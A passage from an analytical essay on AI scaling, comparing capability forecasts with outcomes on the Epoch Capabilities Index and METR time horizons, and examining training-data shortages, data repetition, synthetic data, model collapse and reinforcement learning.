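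ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, checked a scenario that had seemed plausible at the start of 2025, in which much more reinforcement learning would quickly let models complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. And Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the trend in the general ability score that became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

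| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Verdict | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finnveden, 2020 | Scores rise along S-curves as loss falls | GPT-4 and PaLM 2 landed broadly on the curves | About right | Scaling |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | By June 2022, 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU | 50% and 68% | Much too slow | Judgment |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Largest training run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024; expert-level play at the game Diplomacy in 2025; heavy AI propaganda | Largest known runs near that size; strong Diplomacy play in 2022; less propaganda | Mostly right, with errors both ways | Judgment, starting from compute trends |
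| ryan_greenblatt's fast scenario, 2025 | Eight-hour tasks by August 2025 | A little over two hours | Too fast | Scaling of reinforcement learning, plus judgment |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | About 75%; measured progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the forecast pace | Too fast | Trends plus judgment |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | ECI of about 170 in November 2026, converted to the current scale | 174 | Slightly too slow | Trend over time |

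Most of the early forecasts that missed underestimated progress, while most of the 2025 misses overestimated it, so it is no longer safe to assume that people always underestimate AI. The MATH result shows how a forecast can miss even when loss falls as the scaling laws predict. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, solved 34% of the problems with one attempt each and 50% when it made many attempts and chose the most common answer.

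Only Finnveden's forecast tests whether a fall in loss brings the expected rise in scores. It is a success for scaling, though it covers averages on fairly simple language tests, on which models have since come close to the maximum score. The ECI forecast extends a trend over calendar time, so its success supports reading 3 rather than reading 1.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI deals with the problem that benchmarks wear out. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score about zero on a test of research mathematics, and every recent model would ace an easy reading test, so no single benchmark can cover the whole period. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that each score follows this equation:

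score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

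Epoch AI adjusts the resulting scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and a week later it found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. The frontier score has risen by about 14 to 17 points a year since 2024, depending on which models and dates Epoch includes.

The size of a point depends on the assumed S-curve. Another curve could fit the benchmarks about as well but space the models differently, so a steady gain of 14 points a year doesn't show that ability itself is growing at a steady rate.

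The choice of benchmarks is a bigger worry. Researchers can't compare models using a test on which they all score zero, so they tend to build and keep tests on which models are starting to improve. An index made from those tests will keep rising even if models aren't improving at many other kinds of work. New benchmarks also have few good scores, which probably makes them look harder than they are, as Ho and colleagues point out.

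A single number also hides differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra scored a record 170 in maths but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167.

### The METR time horizon

METR uses a more natural unit, the time a task takes skilled people. It times them on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model try every task, typically eight times. It fits a curve for the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

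In March 2026, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, at about 12 hours. For an 80% chance of success, it was only a little over one hour. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, an eightfold rise in a year. That pace would have taken the leading model to about 48 hours by November, but METR's March suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so it could not have confirmed that. METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

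The horizon's exponential growth and the ECI's straight line largely show the same thing, though people often contrast them. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with their capability score, with a good fit (R² = 0.85). Equal increases in the score therefore multiply the horizon by about the same factor, and whether AI progress looks exponential depends partly on which measure is used.

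The individual figures are fragile because there are few long tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. When its researchers left out publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's figure fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can matter. *How to game the METR plot* made the same complaint about an earlier version, which had only 14 tasks in the range that then determined the leading models' scores. Many of those 14 involved machine learning and cybersecurity, which AI companies are working on anyway.

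The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a problem that remains untested.

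Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes probably required little improvement in ability.

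### Why OpenAI's loss broke its trend and the index did not

OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026, but the fall did not show up in the ECI or in METR's own capability index, the MCI, as it should have if loss drives ability. According to Techkoll, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggested a reason in a research note on 5 December 2026, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

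They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, and according to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, does not reduce it. Benchmarks in both indexes let models write at length, so a model that gets better at using the extra length can score higher with almost the same loss. METR thinks the balance between lowering loss and making better use of long outputs has shifted over time at OpenAI.

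The first half of this explanation is well supported. OpenAI's models improved enormously during the long period when their loss stayed flat, and Kaplan has said that large-scale reinforcement learning raised Anthropic's capability scores a lot with almost no change in loss. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's ECI trend steepened in 2024, in the middle of that flat period.

The second half of this explanation has less support. For the ECI to stay on its line in 2026, gains from longer outputs must have slowed just as loss began to fall faster, and by about enough to offset the effect. That could have happened, but no published measurement shows it. One test would be to give every model the same small allowance of output tokens. If the explanation is right, the break should then appear in the scores. The break may also be just starting to show in the ECI, since Epoch described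 the record of 174 as ahead of the earlier trend.

Until someone runs such a test, a forecast of loss is a poor guide to the date of an ability.

### Work outside the benchmarks

Forecasts match outcomes less closely as the tasks become more like a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

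METR found something similar when it added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks lack an automatic check, which makes them hard to train for with reinforcement learning.

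Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and compared them with the length of real tasks that the same models completed with the same reliability. The converted horizons were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal data implied about 12 minutes.

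Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Some real requests are vague or impossible, and if a fifth of them can't be done by anyone, no model will reach 80% at any length. Converting an index into a 27-hour horizon also extrapolates a fitted line beyond the length of most of the tasks used to fit it. But the known errors in the horizon are factors of two or three, so a large gap remains unexplained. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied, so the models fell further behind that trend on harder material.

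Even a correct horizon would not measure how much work an employer can hand over to a model. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, since a model that needs help half as often may have more complicated failures that take longer to fix.

The claim that scaling has tracked predictions is therefore well supported for loss and fairly well supported for average benchmark scores, provided that scaling includes reinforcement learning and better methods. There was never a scaling law for real work, so forecasters based their numbers on benchmarks. Those numbers were much too high compared with the first internal data from OpenAI and Google.

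## Whether there is enough training data

Hoffmann's recipe needs training text to grow along with the model, but people write new text slowly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples each year. Patel's Skeptic expected this mismatch to end scaling, and said that people who hear "five orders of magnitude" too easily imagine a fivefold shortage rather than a 100,000-fold one.

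### The size of the shortage

Training compute is C = 6ND, and Hoffmann's recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter, which means N = D/20. Putting the second equation into the first gives C = 0.3 × D², or

D = √(C / 0.3)

Skeptic assumed a training run of 10^35 FLOP, an estimate of the compute needed to train a model that could write a scientific paper readers couldn't tell from a human's. By the formula, that run would need about 5.8 × 10^17 tokens.

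Skeptic was right that the requirement was nearly five orders of magnitude larger than the largest training sets of 2023, which held roughly 10 trillion tokens (10^13). But developers were using only part of the available text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text exist. The requirement is about 1,900 times that amount, a gap of a little over three orders of magnitude.

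| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Multiple of 300 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10^25 | 13 trillion | 0.04 |
| 5 × 10^28 | 410 trillion | 1.4 |
| 10^31 | 5,800 trillion | 19 |
| 10^35 | 580,000 trillion | 1,900 |

The need for text grows with the square root of compute, so if 10^35 is too high by a factor of 10,000, the shortage shrinks by a factor of 100. Barnett and Besiroglu regarded this kind of calculation as an upper bound, so Skeptic's number is probably too high, though nobody knows by how much.

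### How Epoch counted the text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, their median estimate for the index was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Epoch adjusted this raw count in two ways to get the 300 trillion. Developers can train on only about 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without noticeably hurting the model. They can also train on the same text several times, which Epoch counted as multiplying the supply by up to five. The 90% range for the adjusted stock is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

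Epoch projected the demand for training text by averaging two forecasts. One extended the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, and the other calculated demand from a forecast of compute. The median projection is that demand will reach the available supply in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032, in a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers often "overtrain", using a smaller model and more text than Hoffmann's recipe suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they use five times the recipe's ratio of tokens to parameters, the date moves to 2027, and at 100 times it moves to 2025.

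In the first version of the study, from 2022, Epoch projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024, which is probably why Skeptic wrote in December 2023 that it would happen "next year". Two findings then moved the date by four years. Carefully filtered web pages were as good for training as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold, and repeating text did little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Epoch doesn't seem to have revised the estimate since, and researchers were still citing it in September 2026. The earlier revision is a reason to treat the 2028 date as approximate, since how much text is usable depends on what developers know how to do with it.

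### Training on the same text again

Researchers call one pass through the training text an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what further passes are worth. In one comparison, a model that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted this formula for the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

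D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Repeated text loses value at a rate set by a fitted constant, R*, of about 15. At that rate, training on the same text four times is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and the limit for any number of passes is about 16 times.

Even that ceiling is generous, because such a formula never allows repetition to do harm. Chai and Xiong (2026) point this out in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, where about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended up worse than a single pass over the same text. A second pass was nearly as good as new text. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as new ones after four or five passes in models trained at about Hoffmann's ratio of text to parameters, and after about ten passes in models trained on far more text per parameter. With unique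 text held fixed, the best number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, overfit more to repeated text than ordinary models.

Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repeating data, so developers can't close the gap through repetition. They would have to get more from each pass through the data. Kim and colleagues tested how far that could go by training models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With standard settings, models that were too large or trained for too long began to memorise the text and got worse. One remedy was weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting was 30 times the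 usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

With unlimited compute, the combined method would need 5.17 times less text than the standard one to reach the same loss. A single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the gain from averaging, so most of the benefit does not require running many models indefinitely. A second experiment continued training an existing model on mathematical text. With 4 billion tokens, the method beat ordinary training on all 73 billion, a reported 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

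Some apparent breakthroughs in training on limited text have turned out to be a matter of tuning. Diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens, seemed to learn more from limited text than ordinary models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) reproduced that result, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model against 3.88 for the ordinary one. When both were trained with strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the advantage had come from poor tuning of the ordinary model. Hiding some tokens from an ordinary model during training still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

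These gains come from changes in method, so they count towards reading 3, but they were measured on training sets about a million times smaller than Epoch's stock. Kim's team fitted a trend that suggests the fivefold gain will persist at larger sizes, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale.

### More kinds of data, and looser filters

Epoch estimated that the world's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens. Adding both to the indexed web would multiply the raw supply by about four, but a token of video probably teaches a model less than a token of text. A model can learn from video how objects fall, but it would learn little about contract law. Computer code is surprisingly useful for English tasks, though. When Muennighoff's team mixed Python programs into English text, the effect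 on those tasks was like doubling the text.

Private messages and closed social networks would bring the total stock of text to about 3,000 trillion tokens. Epoch calculated that this extra text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and doubted that developers could use much of it. Several companies own the data, and training on people's private messages would violate their privacy. Paying people to write is not very practical either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

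Developers also discard a lot of data. One widely used open dataset keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in a pool collected by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared an unfiltered pool of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered pool if they trained on it for long enough. These larger models even benefited from added web pages whose words had been shuffled into random order, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

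Other small-scale results favour filtering. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models with 350 million parameters learned more from well-filtered text, repeated several times, than from a random sample. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that using all the unfiltered text worked better than repeating strictly filtered text many times, but suggested that a moderate filter would probably beat both. The results differ mostly because the best filter depends on compute. If there is only enough compute to train on a small part of the web, it makes sense to use the best part. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full 240-trillion-token pool could become the best choice once training runs reach about 10^30 FLOP. That is 20 times the compute of the run in which Epoch expects the usable text to run out, so looser filters would help only some time after the shortage begins.

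Skeptic was right that the ordinary remedies don't supply enough data for a run of 10^35 FLOP, even on generous assumptions. If images and video were as good as text, and Kim's fivefold gain held at full size, the 1,900-fold shortage would shrink to nearly 90-fold. Including every private message would cut it to about 40-fold. The remaining option is text that models write themselves.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

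Language models can generate more than enough text to train on. OpenAI's models were reportedly already producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The worry is that a model can't learn anything new from its own output and may gradually forget what it did know.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed how the forgetting happens. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of a million, and a perfect model generates a million documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, and if so, no later generation can recover it. Rare material therefore disappears first. Over many generations, the output becomes more uniform and the models' own errors build up.

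To test this on a language model, the researchers further trained a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from the articles, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the process. When each generation saw only its predecessor's text, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points from the baseline of 34 for the model trained on real articles. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers instead kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

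The paper that made model collapse famous also contains most of the solution. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a simple remedy that later researchers proposed, keeping human text and adding generated text to it. Developers still have web archives from before 2022, and they choose what to train on. Collapse is mainly a danger for someone who scrapes the web carelessly after it has filled with machine-written pages.

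To replace the missing human text, synthetic data has to teach the model something new, not just avoid causing collapse. Developers can check the output, as they do in reinforcement learning, so that the model trains only on answers found to be right. They can also use compute to bring out what the original text implied but never stated. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a training set, taught a model to write the second from the first, and used it to produce new documents for the whole collection. They trained models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. On question-answering tests, adding the synthetic documents produced up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much real text.

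This large gain came from a model trained on the same collection, without a stronger model to learn from. But it doesn't show that the process can continue, because a second round would start from documents whose connections the first had already used. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as maths and programming, where answers are easy to check. Leading companies have surely learned more since then but have published little of it.

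### How much better the data has become

Token counts also miss improvements in text quality. In September 2026, Patel and Han tried to measure these separately from improvements in the models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked an open dataset and an openly published training recipe, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2. The first dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The last was UltraFineWeb, drawn from the whole web with filters that predict which pages will improve a model. They then paired each of the seven recipes with each of the seven datasets.

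They trained models with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, adjusting model size and learning rate to suit each. Every model used the same tokenizer and was scored on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. To measure a gain, they took the score the 2019 version reached with a given amount of compute and checked how little compute the newer version needed to match it.

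At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient over six years, or about 1.51-fold a year, and newer model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 1.24-fold a year. The two gains were fairly independent, in that adding the effect of the recipe to the effect of the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. However, replacing both the 2019 recipe and the 2019 dataset made training only about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57-fold a year, compared with the 44 times expected if the gains had fully multiplied.

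The largest of these runs used about 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla, and there are good reasons to think the balance is different at the frontier. Many model improvements keep very large training runs from breaking down, so they have no effect on smaller runs that would have been stable anyway. Patel and Han think this, rather than greater efficiency at a given size, was the main contribution of model research. Small models also gain the most from clean text because they have little capacity for anything else, which fits Mohri's finding that the advantage of filtering disappears in larger models with more training. The choice of tests also affected the results. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because the tests reward knowledge of ordinary English web pages.

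The result still weakens reading 1. Between 2019 and 2025, models trained with the same amount of compute became much more capable, and in this experiment most of the improvement came from people preparing better text. The result doesn't show that the improvement can continue. Most of the later datasets are selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve the data.

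In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concludes, more hopefully, that AI systems that can do machine-learning research could take over the work of improving training data. Patel reasons that the data got better through improved filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. This would support reading 4. But Patel and Han's study supports only the part about filtering, because it did not test methods of making synthetic data.

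### How much less data people need

One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it reaches the same ability with less data. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold". That figure is at the top of the range, since the ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a million for one trained on 200 trillion.

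One objection, made by Patel's Believer in 2023, is that evolution did much of the learning in advance, and that the genome is a compressed summary of hundreds of millions of years of experience. Patel now answers that the genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold anything like a trained network, since frontier models take up terabytes. Evolution may instead have supplied good settings and goals for learning, leaving each person to learn the content.

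This answer deals with stored knowledge, but a small amount of well-chosen structure can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey et al., 2018) showed how much people depend on what they bring to a task. People finished a simple game in under two minutes, but took more than twenty when the researchers disguised its objects so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a key. Some of what the players knew came from childhood and some from evolution, and the experiment can't separate the two. It does show that comparing an adult with an untrained network is unfair. A trained language model can also pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt.

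Sight and the other senses give a child far more data than language does, perhaps tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by Patel's estimate. Counting this data would reduce the gap to somewhere between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. Patel argues that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, so most of it can't be essential. That seems right for any single sense, though a blind child still has touch, hearing and a body to experiment with.

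The brain is also larger than any current model, with about 100 trillion connections against perhaps 5 trillion parameters, and larger models need less data. But under Hoffmann's formula, size can explain only part of why people need less data than models. Making a network infinitely large removes only the size term, so a developer who started from the best balance of size and text could match the original performance with about a tenth of the text by Patel's estimate, or about a seventh with the corrected constants. The saving may be smaller than that, because Xu and colleagues found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than the formula predicts. Scaling up today's networks under reading 1 therefore won't produce a learner as efficient as a person.

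Patel's most persuasive argument is about how models learn after pretraining. By then a model has been trained on more text than anyone could read, so it should no longer need a head start from evolution. Yet companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes to teach it one more professional skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. The model may also attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

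Whether inefficient learning matters depends on the task. A company trains a model once and then runs it in billions of sessions, so teaching it common tasks can be worthwhile even if it learns them very inefficiently. The company can't rely on this for tasks that hardly anyone has done before, or that require knowledge found only inside one firm.

### Whether the shortage has arrived

A shortage of public text did not stop progress in 2024. The best evidence against an early shortage is that Anthropic kept improving during OpenAI's long plateau, with the same public web to draw on. The plateau alone might have suggested that data had run out, but it ended in 2026 even though the web had hardly grown.

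However, the stock of human text is no longer ample. If frontier training sets hold up to hundreds of trillions of tokens, they are as large as Epoch's estimate of the stock, and 2026 is the first year in the range Epoch gave for when this would happen. The companies don't publish how much of their text is synthetic or repeated, so outsiders can't tell whether they still have unused human text or have already learned to do without more of it.

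Developers have postponed the shortage of pretraining data, mainly by using text better, which counts as progress under reading 3. The shortage is a much bigger problem under reading 1, because with fixed methods and human text, training can't go far beyond 5 × 10^28 FLOP without departing from Hoffmann's recipe. Epoch estimates that developers could then use up to 100 times as much compute by enlarging only the model before the gains level off. That would be enough only if transformative AI needs far less compute than Skeptic assumed.

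Records of how people do their jobs are now the scarcer material, since the work behind a finished document seldom reaches the internet. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. A delay of two decades would change the answer for 2040, though a delay of a few years would make little difference. The length of the delay depends largely on how many examples a model needs to learn each new job, and Patel sees little sign that this number is falling.

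## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as further things to scale

A model can learn a task by trial and error, even with no record of how people do it, as long as there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. In 2023, Patel's Believer counted on this to make up for the missing text.

### How the training works

The model makes perhaps 64 separate attempts at each task, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. A program called a checker gives a 1 to each attempt that passes and a 0 to the rest. Training then makes the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. Because the checker scores only the final result, training also reinforces any useless steps in an attempt that reaches the right answer. These accidents average out only over many attempts.

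In Patel's example, a model completes a long proof, or writes the 500 lines of code for a software change, in 1 of 100 attempts. Rewarding the successes raises the rate to 10 in 100 and later to 90 in 100. Developers then assign changes of 1,000 lines, which the improved model occasionally completes, and repeat the process. They need harder tasks because common versions of the method compare each attempt with the average for the same task. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task and all of them pass, none is better than average and the model learns nothing.

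The model also learns nothing if all 64 attempts fail, so training has to start from a strong base model. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64. For a model that succeeds once in a million, the chance is about 1 in 16,000, and nearly all the compute is wasted. DeepMind ran into this problem with AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Bouchard (2025) recounts in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* that AlphaStar could not learn the game from scratch, so DeepMind first trained it to imitate human players. It then played the equivalent of 60,000 years of games against itself.

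Even with a good base model, reinforcement learning provides little information per attempt. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. At a success rate of 1 in 100, the average is only 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain anyway. Pretraining, by contrast, gives the model a correction at every token. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as next-token prediction for the same compute.

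### Whether it adds abilities or brings them out

Skeptics objected in 2023 that reinforcement learning is good at bringing out abilities a model already has, but that nobody had shown it could add new ones. Researchers have tested this by giving the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at the same problems, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

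Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem in a test on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the test and the base model about 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves over 99% and the trained model still solves 60%. Training would have made the model far more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve.

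*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern across several model families, training algorithms and kinds of task, including maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when k was small, and the base models scored higher when it was large. The base models could also already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers with reasonable probability. Lucky guesses explain some of the base models' success. In the AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right answer. Guessing helps much less in programming, but the base models caught up there too.

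Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite result in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it beat its base model over a wide range of k, even on some tasks where the base model failed every time. The two results are compatible if short training mostly reinforces methods the model already has, while long training teaches it new ones. Skeptic's claim would then fairly describe the early, brief training runs.

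The claim also gets weaker as tasks get longer. If training raises a base model's success rate from 80% to 99% per step, its chance of finishing a 69-step task goes from about one in five million to one in two. No employer could have used the base model for that task, and an experiment with a few thousand attempts would almost certainly have recorded no successes, even if the model "already had" the ability in the sense that it could do every step.

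OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their strongest systems, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison at the frontier. The indirect evidence since 2025 is mixed. Models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and a base model seems very unlikely to have produced those proofs in any practical number of attempts. But Pachocki, who has seen the unreleased models, still describes most techniques as harnessing an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Skeptic could say almost the same thing, but it no longer works as an objection to scaling, because bringing out latent abilities has turned out to be very useful.

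### The change of pace in 2024

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning sped up progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since then, while the best score among other models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If the slower trend had continued, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month.

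The two lines are based on only 13 and 10 record-setting models, and Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so there is no evidence of how models without long reasoning would have done since. The timing also fits a bit poorly with reasoning models being the cause. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a 90% acceleration but dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The same analysis found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024.

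Comparing models with similar pretraining gives better evidence about the cause. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists losses along with scores on Anthropic's version of the index. These scores differ from Epoch's by up to two points.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
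| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's scale, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Some of it probably comes from a newer base model. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. Epoch gives GPT-4.1 a score of 137.5, so if the guess is right, nearly half of the 18-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Epoch's scale was there before OpenAI turned GPT-4.1 into o3.

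GPT-4o and o1 make a cleaner comparison, since Redwood takes GPT-4o to be the base of o1. The gain between them was about 14 points. DeepSeek's models allow a similar comparison, with a published training method. Epoch gives DeepSeek-V3 133.1 points and R1, which DeepSeek made from the same base model and released within a month, 139.7. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI instead scaled up pretraining, using roughly ten times the compute of GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored 5 points below o1.

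According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar factor only in late 2025. Epoch's scores support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. Many people credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research, which would be evidence for reading 4. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, which would be evidence for reading 2.

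That explanation fits the size of the jump better than its date. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7 points higher than its predecessor at about the same loss. Either Anthropic waited several months before scaling the method up, or something else contributed.

### What more training and longer answers buy

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. It has to write more tokens to do more computation on a hard problem, and the extra tokens let it store intermediate results, check them and go back after a mistake. Base models gain little from extra length because they tend to drift off track or repeat themselves. Reinforcement learning favours the habits that make length useful, since attempts in which the model catches its own errors succeed more often.

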